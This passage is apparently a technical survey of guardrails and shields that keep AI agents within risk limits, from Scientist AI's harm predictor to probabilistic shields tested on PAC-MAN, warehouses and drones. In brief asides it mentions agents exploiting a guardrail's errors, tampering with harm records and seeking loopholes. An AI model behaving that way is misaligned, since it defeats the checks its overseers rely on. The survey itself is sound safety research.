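Overcaution is harder to fix by adjusting a limit, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action will be harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent without a mentor, which can either carry out a task or abstain for a reward of zero. The reward for the task can be arbitrarily negative, but similar inputs have similar rewards. The agent abstains outside a trusted region. Inside it, the agent acts by default and abstains only if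 the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. The analysis assumes that the inputs are independent of each other.

### Replacing the exact posterior with a trained network

A computer can calculate an exact posterior over 1,024 lists, but not over theories of the real world. A co-author who introduced the work on the AI Alignment Forum anticipated the objection that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and agreed with it. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior, but note that finding the set of plausible theories would be much harder than estimating the posterior, and that the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

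Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this plan in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system, Scientist AI, contains a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Most texts in its training data are presented as claims, such as "the seller wrote that the plank is safe", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the plank is safe. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. This is meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals of its own, which could lead it to understate a danger.

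The 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability of harm rather than the highest probability that any plausible theory gives. It is therefore closer to the average in the slot-machine experiment than to the worst-case rule, and it relies on a conservative threshold to allow for errors. In the plank example, it would give the possibility that the plank is rotten a weight of 2%.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of harm by more than a set amount over the whole deployment:

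P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in training favours such patterns. But the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than proving one. They also make it a separate condition, even with a perfect posterior, that blocking individual releases keeps the total risk low enough.

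The theorem measures danger by the posterior rather than the real world, and it doesn't cover misuse or isolated honest mistakes. The 2024 bounds apply to the real world, but only if the posterior is exact. Neither result bounds the real probability of harm when a trained network supplies the estimates. The 2026 proposal lists requirements for converting texts into claims but doesn't give a finished algorithm. So far, LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, says only that it expects the system to be used as a guardrail for other AI systems.

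Designers can also calibrate a guardrail on past examples, without a posterior over theories. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a finite number of examples can give a guarantee if proposals keep coming from the same distribution, though the guardrail may have to block everything to meet it. Once blocking changes what the agent proposes next, the guardrail's performance on the old examples may no longer show how well it works.

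### Deciding what counts as harm

A fall into a ditch is easy to define, but most harms aren't. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest writing the safety rule in ordinary language and assigning probabilities to its possible readings. If a rule forbids "damaging the garden", the guardrail could assign some probability to a reading that counts flattened flowers as damage. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave the choice of harmful event to the designers and call it a very difficult normative question. They think a definition that could withstand an agent's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They expect an imperfect definition to be enough for their purposes, because the definition affects only the guardrail and training never rewards the predictor for avoiding the event.

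Their guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it abstains. It measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the threshold is 1. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% adds 1.1 to the log-odds, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the probability from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4, so the guardrail allows it, even though the increase is fifty times as large in percentage points. The comparison also assumes that abstaining is safe, which isn't true of a robot that stops halfway across a loose plank.

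Comparing an action with abstaining can also miss harm that would have happened anyway. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes a counterfactual definition, on which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, from a causal definition, on which it harms her if it causes the harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a burglar the code to a house, and another chatbot would have given it if the first had refused. The owner would have been no better off, so the first chatbot's answer isn't harmful on the counterfactual definition, but it can still be a cause of the burglary. A guardrail that measures only the added risk would allow the answer.

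Even a good definition of harm has to connect to data, and the data contain only records of harm. As with the pessimistic agent's typed reward, a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records. The evidence then starts to favour the theory of recorded harm, under which hidden harm doesn't count. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until the records first fail. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, but only if the designers define harm to include tampering.

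## Probabilistic shields computed by model checking

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail has to weigh several theories of the world. If designers already have one model they trust, they can calculate each action's risk directly from it. They do this by model checking, which computes the exact probability that a stated property holds in the model, such as the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Shields that use model checking developed from an older kind that doesn't involve probabilities.

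### A shield that allows no risk

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built a shield that keeps an agent out of unsafe states altogether. In one example, the agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to keep the heating cost low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed.

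The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 6 litres flow in and none flow out, which would fill the tank from 94 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

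The computer finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. It starts with the unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into one of them. It repeats this until no more states can be added. The agent can stay safe forever from any of the remaining states, and the shield allows the actions that are certain to lead to another of these states. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

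Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the safety rules as long as the real environment behaves only in ways the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, that action could lead to an accident whatever the agent did next. The shield is therefore fully permissive, meaning it never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe.

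The model can be quite coarse. For the tank, it has to include the possible flow rates but not their probabilities, and it can leave out the heating cost, which the agent learns for itself.

In the experiments, the shields did little harm to performance and often helped. A shielded car in a driving simulation never hit a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield enforced rules about when to surface without changing the score. Shielded agents also found the best policy for the water tank much sooner than unshielded ones.

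In a grid world with a moving opponent, the shield's design mattered more. The agent could submit either one action or a ranked list of three, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only the agent that submitted three actions and received no penalty for the unsafe ones found the shortest path.

### When everything is slightly dangerous

The model behind this shield lists what can happen but not how likely it is, so the shield treats an accident with a one-in-a-billion chance the same as one with a 50% chance. Suppose the garden robot's bridge has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing, and staying in the house carries a similar risk of fire. The robot then cannot be certain of staying safe from any state, so the shield blocks every action.

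Heck and colleagues point out that even when some actions are perfectly safe, a shield of this kind may block most of the others. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sensors and motors that occasionally fail. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, and a shield that assumes they could fail at any moment is too cautious to be useful. The survey recommends giving the failures a probability and keeping the chance of an accident low.

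### From watching ghosts to a table of risks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020; first posted in 2018) uses model checking to compute a probabilistic shield. Its main example is the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. A state is unsafe if a ghost has caught PAC-MAN.

They first learn how the ghosts move by watching each ghost in small mazes and counting which way it turns at each junction. They keep separate counts for each zone PAC-MAN might be in relative to the ghost, such as near or far and north or south. If a ghost has come to a junction 200 times while PAC-MAN was close by to the north, and has turned north 150 times, the model gives it a 75% probability of turning north in that situation. Because the zones are relative to the ghost, a few small mazes provide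 enough data, and the same ghost model also works in larger mazes. The shield then treats these estimated probabilities as exact.

Next, Jansen and colleagues build an MDP that contains only what affects safety: the maze, the positions of PAC-MAN and the ghosts, and whose turn it is. It leaves out the dots, which affect the score but not whether a ghost catches PAC-MAN. Each dot is either still there or gone, so 100 dots have about 10³⁰ combinations. For the classic maze, the full MDP would have roughly 10⁵⁰ states, while the smaller one has about 10¹².

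A model-checking program called Storm then calculates the risk of each action in each state, defined as the lowest probability of capture that PAC-MAN can still achieve after taking that action. The results go into a table that the shield uses during the game.

Finally, the shield compares the available actions with each other. It allows an action if

δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk of any available action

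where the designer chooses δ (delta) between 0 and 1. At a delta of 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. A higher delta makes the shield stricter. At 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it allows everything.

| Risk of the safest action | Highest risk allowed, delta 0.5 | Highest risk allowed, delta 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 37.5% |
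| 60% | 100% | 75% |

Jansen and colleagues compare risks in this way because some situations are dangerous whatever the agent does. A shield with a fixed risk limit of 5% would block every action in the last two rows, while the delta-shield always allows at least one.

The rule has odd effects at both ends of the table, though. If the safest action carries no risk, the delta-shield blocks every action with any risk, just as the deterministic shield does. If the garden bridge were perfectly safe, the robot could not use the plank at any delta above 0, even if the plank failed only once in a billion crossings. At a delta of 0.5, the shield blocks nothing once the safest action has a risk of 50% or more, which is when a bad choice may matter most. Heck and colleagues also experiment with a version that limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. With a limit of two percentage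 points, it would allow risks of up to 2% in the first row and 32% in the third.

### What the numbers assume about later moves

Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield allows at least one action in every state where the agent has any. The safest action always passes the shield's test, so the shield does not change the lowest risk the agent can achieve from any state.

Each risk in the table holds only if the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may still lead to an accident with high probability.

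As Heck and colleagues note, a delta-shield doesn't guarantee any limit on the total risk of an accident. For example, if an agent can make either a cautious move with a 1% chance of an accident or a hasty one with an 11% chance at every step, ten cautious moves carry a total risk of 9.6%. One hasty move followed by nine cautious ones carries 18.7%, which is less than twice as much, so a shield that looks ten steps ahead with a delta of 0.5 allows the hasty move, even though that move by itself is eleven times as dangerous. The numbers are the same at the next step, so the shield allows it again. An agent that always makes the hasty move has a 69% chance of an accident within ten steps.

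Jansen and colleagues describe a stricter alternative. The model checker could calculate each action's risk assuming that the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards, and the shield could block every action whose risk is above a fixed limit. The calculated risk would then be an upper bound, whatever the agent did later. But such a shield may leave the agent with no action in some states, and it may be too restrictive to be useful. In the example, the worst case is ten hasty moves, which carry a total risk of 69%. Making the first move cautiously lowers this only to 65%. A shield with a fixed limit of 20% would therefore block both the hasty and the cautious move, even though an agent that always moves cautiously stays well below that limit.

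### Making the calculation feasible

Even without the dots, 10¹² states are too many to check at once. Jansen and colleagues therefore look only ten steps ahead. This lets the computer ignore everything that can't happen within that time, including ghosts too far away to reach PAC-MAN. It also limits the effect of errors in the ghost model, which add up over longer periods. Without a time limit, the probability of an accident in their examples is often 100% whatever the agent does, and the shield then couldn't distinguish good moves from bad ones.

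Because the shield never removes the safest action, the risks in one state don't depend on what the shield blocks in another. The computer can therefore calculate each state's risks separately and in parallel. Each calculation involves an MDP of about a million states. The largest maze required 269,426 calculations, which took five and a half hours on a single processor, or less than a tenth of a second each.

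Treating each ghost separately also greatly reduces the computation, because the number of states multiplies with every additional ghost. If one ghost would catch PAC-MAN with a probability of 10% and another with 20%, and the two events are independent, the probability that at least one catches him is 28%.

This shortcut can badly underestimate the risk when the best escape from one ghost leads towards another. Suppose PAC-MAN is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. It could escape from either ghost alone by running the other way, so the separate risks and the combined figure are all zero, even though PAC-MAN has no way out.

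The shield can also calculate risks while the agent is running instead of beforehand. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this for agents that make decisions only at certain points. For example, a service robot that enters a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the far end. Meanwhile, the shield calculates the risk of each turn for every position that the other robots might have reached by then. It never has to analyse junctions that the robot doesn't visit, so the method can also handle large or changing buildings. However, there is no upper limit on how long a calculation may take, so the robot must be able to wait safely at the junction until the shield has finished.

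### PAC-MAN and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues compared a shielded and an unshielded agent over 300 training games in each maze. PAC-MAN gained 10 points for each dot and lost 1 point for each step. It gained 500 points for clearing the maze and lost 500 if a ghost caught it, and either event ended the game.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Time to build shield |
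|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% | 61 minutes |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score by 469 points but produced no wins. Nearly every game there ended in capture, so an average score of 340 means PAC-MAN had collected about 840 points, after the deduction for steps, before a ghost caught it. That total requires at least 84 dots. Without the shield, it had collected about 371 points, which requires at least 37 dots. The shield therefore helped PAC-MAN survive long enough to eat many more dots, but not all of them.

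Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep PAC-MAN from being surrounded. The shield blocks a move into a ghost's path, but it can miss moves that lead into a trap if the trap closes only after the tenth step. Once the trap starts to close, every move is high-risk and the shield can only pick the least risky ones. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately probably makes this worse, for the reason the corridor example shows.

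The shield did not guarantee safety. A game ends only in a win or a capture, so the win rates imply that a ghost still caught the shielded PAC-MAN in 16% of games in the smallest maze, 60% with two ghosts and 93% with three.

The unshielded agent was also a weak baseline. Its decisions depended on only three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. Jansen and colleagues call the resulting policies basic reflex controllers. The agent lost 96% of its games against a single ghost, so it had a lot to gain from any kind of lookahead. A shield would probably improve a better agent less.

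The second experiment took place in a simulated warehouse, where forklifts collect packages from shelves and bring them to an exit. The learning agent drove one forklift. It gained 20 points for loading a package, 20 for delivering it, and 500 for delivering every package. It lost 1 point per step and 500 for a collision. Jansen and colleagues shielded the agent only at the crossings nearest the exit, where all the forklifts have to pass, and varied the number of crossings.

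| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding the first four crossings produced more than three quarters of the increase in wins, and shielding more than eight made hardly any further difference. A designer who knows where accidents tend to happen can therefore get most of the benefit by doing only a small part of the calculation. Even with eight crossings shielded, 29% of the games did not end in a win.

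### Weakening the shield when progress stalls

A shield that prevents every accident can also keep agents from completing their task. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) tested shields on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. When the agents moved at random, they collided in 73% of runs and reached their targets in 27%. A conservative shield prevented all collisions, but both agents reached their targets in only 5% of runs because the shield often forced them to stay where they were. A more permissive shield also prevented all collisions, and the success rate rose to 93%.

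In 41% of runs with three agents that could see only the neighbouring cells, the permissive shield at some point couldn't offer an agent any action that was certain to be safe, a problem the delta-shield avoids.

Jansen and colleagues use iterative weakening to keep an overly strict shield from blocking progress. The shield lowers delta slightly when the agent's performance stops improving and restores the original value when the agent makes progress again. For example, if the safest action has a risk of 2%, lowering delta from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the highest allowed risk from 4% to 5%. Changing delta requires no new calculations because the risks are already in the table. Both PAC-MAN and the warehouse agent trained with this feature, so some of the accidents may have happened while the shield was weaker than usual.

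Weakening the shield by lowering delta doesn't help an agent that gets stuck because it always has a perfectly safe option. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action at any delta above 0, even 0.01, and allows all of them at exactly 0. The garden robot with a perfectly safe bridge would have this problem. A limit on the difference between risks would let the designer relax the shield gradually.

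A changing shield also weakens a theoretical guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in an ordinary MDP will also do so with a shield, since the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This argument requires the shield's rules to stay the same, because an agent whose shield changes with its progress is learning in an environment that keeps changing.

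Jansen and colleagues also suggest including the goal in the shield's specification, if it can be expressed in formal logic. The agent could then optimise its performance while staying sufficiently safe. This avoids choosing a weight for safety against reward, which they consider similar to the difficulty of designing a good reward.

### Taking the shield away

An agent trained with a shield may be unsafe once the shield is removed, because without accidents it gets no bad reward from which to learn that an action is dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two remedies for shields that replace unsafe actions with safe ones. The agent can receive either a penalty for the action it chose or the reward for the action the shield carried out. With the second remedy, the agent may learn to choose unsafe actions freely, because the shield always corrects them. But even penalties don't guarantee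 that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. During training, all the shielded agents did better than the unshielded ones. But most of the final policies trained with a shield behaved less safely than those trained without one, even when the shield gave the agent a negative reward for every blocked action. The researchers conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs it after training.

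### From games to drones and robots

In their 2025 survey, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues use a fixed risk limit in place of the delta rule. The shield allows an action if the lowest risk the agent can still achieve over a set number of steps is within the limit. This avoids the delta rule's leniency in dangerous states, and designers can state the limit as a percentage. The shield still assumes that the agent will make safe choices later. Some states may have no action that meets the limit, so the designer has to specify a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available.

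*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the rule with a simulated delivery drone that must avoid buildings. In each cell of the grid, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The shields use a 20-step lookahead and risk limits of 0%, 3% and 5%.

Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther away from them. With a limit of 0%, it took a long detour around the building and received less reward. Lower limits led to fewer crashes. Surprisingly, the drones allowed a small risk learned faster and received more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one allowed no risk. According to the survey, this is because these shields leave the agent fewer routes to explore but keep most of the useful ones open.

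In a second demonstration, with two drones, the deterministic shield assumes that the other drone is trying to collide. The shielded drone never crashed and learned its delivery route much faster than the unshielded drone, which eventually earned about as much reward but only after many collisions.

Applications outside simulations are still at an early stage. Researchers first used shields mainly in computer games, including Atari games, and have only recently begun to use them in robotics and automated driving. Other work extends shields to agents that can't observe the full state, to continuous movement and to groups of agents. According to the survey, the current limit is models with billions of states, and real applications may need far larger ones.

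Even with a bigger model, a shield would still depend on the model being accurate. A shield can keep a drone out of every state that its model labels a collision, but it can't ensure that the drone's camera recognises a building. It also can't protect PAC-MAN from a ghost that moves differently in a large maze than it did in the small ones.

People could look for such errors by checking the shield's decisions, but this is difficult. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that the formal methods that produce shields automatically also make their decisions hard to interpret, often as hard as the learned policy's. In the PAC-MAN shield, the only record of why a move is too dangerous is a number in a very long table.

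## Shields that guarantee a limit on total risk

A delta-shield does not track the risks an agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues studied shields that keep the total risk of a run within a limit, whatever policy the agent follows. They assumed that the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly. They proved that even then, a shield that always enforces the limit must sometimes interfere with a policy that would have stayed within it.

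### How small risks add up

In a garden version of their first example, the robot has to cross two ditches on the way to the shed. Each ditch has a safe bridge and a plank with a 10% chance of a fall. The last stretch of path is icy, and the robot falls there 10% of the time whichever crossings it used. If it uses both bridges, its total risk is 10%. If it uses both planks, it arrives safely with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so its total risk is 27.1%.

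At a delta of 0.5, the shield that Jansen and colleagues introduced allows an action if its risk is at most twice the lowest achievable risk. If the robot takes the first plank and is as careful as possible afterwards, its risk is 19%. This is less than twice the lowest achievable risk of 10%, so the shield allows the first plank. Once the robot is across, the lowest achievable risk is 10% again, so the shield allows the second plank too.

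Heck and colleagues consider only two optional risks, but the same calculation works for a longer route. With twenty ditches, the shield would allow all twenty planks, and a robot that used them all would fall with probability 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 89%.

A fixed threshold for each action has the same weakness. To keep the calculation manageable, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores the risk the agent ran before reaching its current state. With a threshold of 20%, it would allow both planks, because the risk from each ditch onward is 19%.

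If 20% is the limit for the whole trip, the robot can use either plank but not both. A shield that permits either plank therefore needs a memory of what the robot did at the first ditch to determine whether the second plank is acceptable.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues define two desirable properties of a shield. Strong safety means that every policy stays within the risk limit once the shield has corrected it. Strong permissiveness means that the shield never changes a policy that already stays within the limit. The original shield by Alshiekh and colleagues has both properties when the risk limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

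Suppose the garden path forks, and chance sends the robot to the left or right ditch with equal probability. Each ditch has a safe bridge and a rotten plank that always breaks. The five states are the fork, the two ditches, the shed and a fall, and the risk limit is 50%. A robot that uses the plank only at the left ditch, or only at the right, falls half the time, which just meets the limit. A robot that uses the plank at whichever ditch it reaches always falls.

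Suppose the robot that always uses the plank had a shield with both properties. The robot arrives at the left ditch and heads for the plank.

If the shield intervenes, it also intervenes against the robot that uses the bridge on the right, because the two robots have behaved identically so far. That robot is safe, so the shield isn't strongly permissive.

If the shield doesn't intervene on the left, it has to intervene on the right, since otherwise the total risk would be 100%. But then it would also stop the robot that uses the bridge on the left and the plank on the right, even though that robot was safe too. So the shield isn't strongly permissive in this case either.

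The argument works for other limits if the robot reaches the ditches less often. For a limit of 1%, suppose the robot reaches each ditch with probability 0.5%, falls immediately with probability 0.5%, and otherwise arrives at the shed. One rotten plank then brings the total risk to exactly 1%, and two bring it to 1.5%.

The limit is on the total risk across all the paths a run might take, but the shield acts only on the path actually taken. When the robot is at the left ditch, the shield can't determine from the robot's history what the robot would have done at the right one. This doesn't matter when the limit is zero, because a risky choice on any single path then breaks it.

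### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can fill this gap with an assumption. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the safest possible choices on every path it didn't take. Their pessimistic shield assumes that it would have made the most dangerous ones. (Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is something else: it plans for the worst plausible world, whereas the pessimistic shield knows the world and assumes the worst about the policy.)

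Each shield keeps a running account along the path. For the optimistic shield, V_min is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from a state, and Q_min is the lowest that remains achievable after the agent's choice there. The account adds up the difference at every step so far:

incurred risk = sum of P(path up to that step) × (Q_min − V_min)

The shield allows a choice if the incurred risk is at most the risk limit minus V_min at the start. Otherwise it substitutes the safest action.

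The pessimistic shield uses the highest probabilities of failure, V_max and Q_max:

incurred safety = sum of P(path up to that step) × (V_max − Q_max)

It allows a choice only if the incurred safety is at least V_max at the start minus the risk limit.

Heck and colleagues calculate both accounts for the route with two planks and an icy path. The risk limit is 20%, and at the first ditch the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the plank and the bridge.

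| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at the start | 10% at the lowest | 27.1% at the highest |
| Risk given the coin toss | 14.5% at the lowest | 23.05% at the highest |
| Account | 4.5 points of incurred risk | 4.05 points of incurred safety |
| Requirement | At most 10 points | At least 7.1 points |
| Decision | Allow | Block |

After blocking the coin toss, the pessimistic shield sends the robot over the first bridge. This lowers the highest possible risk from 27.1% to 19% and brings the incurred safety to 8.1 points, so the shield allows any choice at the second ditch. But at the first ditch, it blocks any choice that takes the plank with a probability above about 12%, even if the robot would have taken the bridge afterwards.

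The optimistic shield errs in the other direction, by allowing too much risk. Suppose the robot tosses its coin at the first ditch and always takes the plank at the second. Its incurred risk reaches 9 points if the toss leads to the bridge and 8.55 if it leads to the plank. The total risk is 23.05%, but the shield never intervenes because the risk counted on each path leaves out the risk on the other, and both figures are under 10. At the fork with the rotten planks, the optimistic shield would let the robot fall every time.

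Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is strongly permissive and the pessimistic shield is strongly safe. The optimistic shield is also weakly safe, which means that some safe policy could have made the same choices the shield has allowed so far on a path. The pessimistic shield is also weakly permissive, which means that it intervenes only if some unsafe policy could have made the same choices. A delta-shield doesn't guarantee even weak safety or weak permissiveness.

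### Saturated shields

At the fork, the pessimistic shield blocks both planks, although allowing one of them would stay within the limit. A shield that allows the left plank and blocks the right one keeps the total risk at 50%. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because it is strongly safe and would no longer be if it allowed any additional policy.

| Shield | Left plank | Right plank | Highest total risk |
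|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-shield, any delta above 0 | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |
| Saturated, favouring the left | Allowed | Blocked | 50% |
| Saturated, favouring the right | Blocked | Allowed | 50% |
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 100% |

A saturated shield can also divide the risk between the two sides, for example by letting the robot choose the left plank with a probability of up to 30% and the right plank with a probability of up to 70%. The risk can be split in infinitely many ways, so even this small example has infinitely many saturated shields, none of which allows everything that another allows. If the left plank saves the robot ten minutes and the right one saves it a second, the designer will want the shield that favours the left, but the other shields satisfy the definition of safety just as well.

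Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every risk limit. Their general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding such a shield. If the MDP has no loops, linear programming can find one.

### Building a shield from past runs

For other cases, they construct a shield step by step from a log of what an agent has tried to do. The first version allows only the safest actions. They then go through the log and, for each recorded history and choice, calculate the highest total risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. They add the choice to the shield only if this risk stays within the limit.

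On the route with two planks and a 20% limit, suppose the log begins with a trip over both planks. Allowing the first plank raises the highest risk to 19%, so the shield allows it. Allowing the second plank after the first would raise the highest risk to 27.1%, so the shield doesn't allow that. A later trip in the log crosses the first bridge and the second plank. Its risk is also 19%, so the shield allows it too. The final shield allows either plank but not both, whereas the pessimistic shield blocks any robot that is certain to take the first plank.

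Every intermediate version of the shield is strongly safe, and with more data the shield approaches a saturated one, though it may never reach it. The order of the log matters because, at the fork, whichever plank comes first gets the whole allowance, even if the agent has little use for that plank. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering early choices through another shield so that low-value choices don't use up the allowance.

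This offline construction needs a log before the shield can allow anything risky, but the online construction can start without one. In the first episode, it allows only the safest actions and records what the agent proposed, including the proposals it blocked. After the episode, it tries to add those choices to the shield in the same way, then uses the enlarged shield in the next episode. So it blocks a new choice when the agent first proposes it, but may allow it in later episodes.

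Updating the shield after every step would spare the agent from waiting, but Heck and colleagues use the fork example to show that it breaks the guarantee. If the robot goes left and proposes the plank, the shield calculates that allowing it would bring the highest risk to 50%, so it adds the plank and lets the robot cross. If the robot goes right instead, the shield has not yet added the left plank, so the same calculation lets it add the right one. The robot therefore falls whichever way it goes, even though each updated shield is safe by itself.

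The calculation on the left is valid only if the shield blocks the right-hand plank in runs that go right, which it doesn't. When the shield changes only between episodes, the same rules apply on both sides of the fork, so the calculated risk covers every path the episode could take.

The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so with a limit of 1%, an agent that trains for 20,000 episodes may still fail about 200 times.

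### Interference and risk in simulation

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks. In one, an agent crosses a slippery 5-by-3 grid with a pit. In two others, a drone makes deliveries on a 13-by-8 or a 21-by-15 grid with obstacles and a zone where it may hit other drones. In the fourth, a power-management problem, a controller tries to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out.

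Each task had three agents. The greedy agent had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety, the timid one had learned to prefer safe choices, and the third picked actions at random. The table gives the results for the greedy drone with a risk limit of 20%.

| Shield | Small grid: actions blocked | Small grid: risk | Large grid: actions blocked | Large grid: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24.0% | 0% | 91.2% |
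| Safest actions only | 79.3% | 0% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Pessimistic | 79.3% | 0% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Online | 46.2% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 19.7% |
| Offline | 34.4% | 20.0% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Offline, without memory | 76.1% | 5.4% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Limit on the difference in risk | 0% | 24.0% | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| Optimistic | 0% | 24.2% | 3.3% | 58.6% |

The offline shield used the whole risk limit on both grids and blocked far fewer actions than the pessimistic shield. The online shield came close to the offline shield's results without data collected in advance. The pessimistic shield tracks risk in an elaborate way, but on every task it did almost no better than a simple rule that allows only the safest actions.

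On the large grid, the delta-shield variant that limits the difference in risk did better than every shield with a guarantee, blocking only 8.5% of actions while meeting the limit. On the small grid, it blocked nothing and missed the limit. In the power-management task, it left the greedy agent's risk at 47.9% even when the limit was 1%. The original delta-shield, which limits the ratio, blocked every risky action on all four tasks because each task has a policy with zero risk.

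The guaranteed shields can be just as restrictive when the risk limit is tight. On the slippery grid, the offline shield blocked 98% of the greedy agent's actions at a 5% limit, about 80% at 10% and 3% at 20%. The agent's risk without a shield was 12.5%, so a shield that blocked actions only when necessary would have blocked none at the 20% limit.

A shield without memory decides from the current state alone, so if it allows an action in a state, it does so regardless of the history. It learns faster from a log but is less able to distinguish safe histories from unsafe ones. On the slippery grid with a 10% risk limit, it blocked 98% of the greedy agent's actions. In the power-management task with a 20% limit, it blocked none of the random agent's actions, whereas the offline shield with memory blocked 16%.

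The risk figures for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while the others come from model checking. In the power-management task, the optimistic shield blocked practically none of the greedy agent's actions, yet the agent's simulated risk with this shield was only 16.5%, against 47.9% without a shield. The simulated figures therefore probably miss failures that happen after the fiftieth step. The tests measured how often the shields interfered but not how much reward the agents lost as a result, so it is unclear whether a shield that blocks one action in four would ruin a delivery or hardly affect it.

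The shields needed modest computing resources. Calculating the lowest achievable risks took under a second for each task. With the greedy agent and a 20% limit, the shield that allows only the safest actions handled 2,200 to 2,900 decisions per second, including simulation time, and the online shield handled 700 to 1,800. The online shield needed up to 432 megabytes of extra memory, while the simpler shields needed less than 14.

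Long episodes slow the online construction. On the small drone grid, it made 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes but only 300 with 200-step episodes. For most agents and tasks, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps.

### Letting the agent divide up its risk

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the agent's present choice. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around it by requiring more from the agent. Each state comes with an allowance, the highest probability of failure that the agent may still run from there. The first allowance is the risk limit. When the agent chooses an action, it also declares an allowance for every state that might come next, and the shield enforces two conditions:

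1. The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the present allowance.
2. No state gets an allowance below the lowest risk achievable from it.

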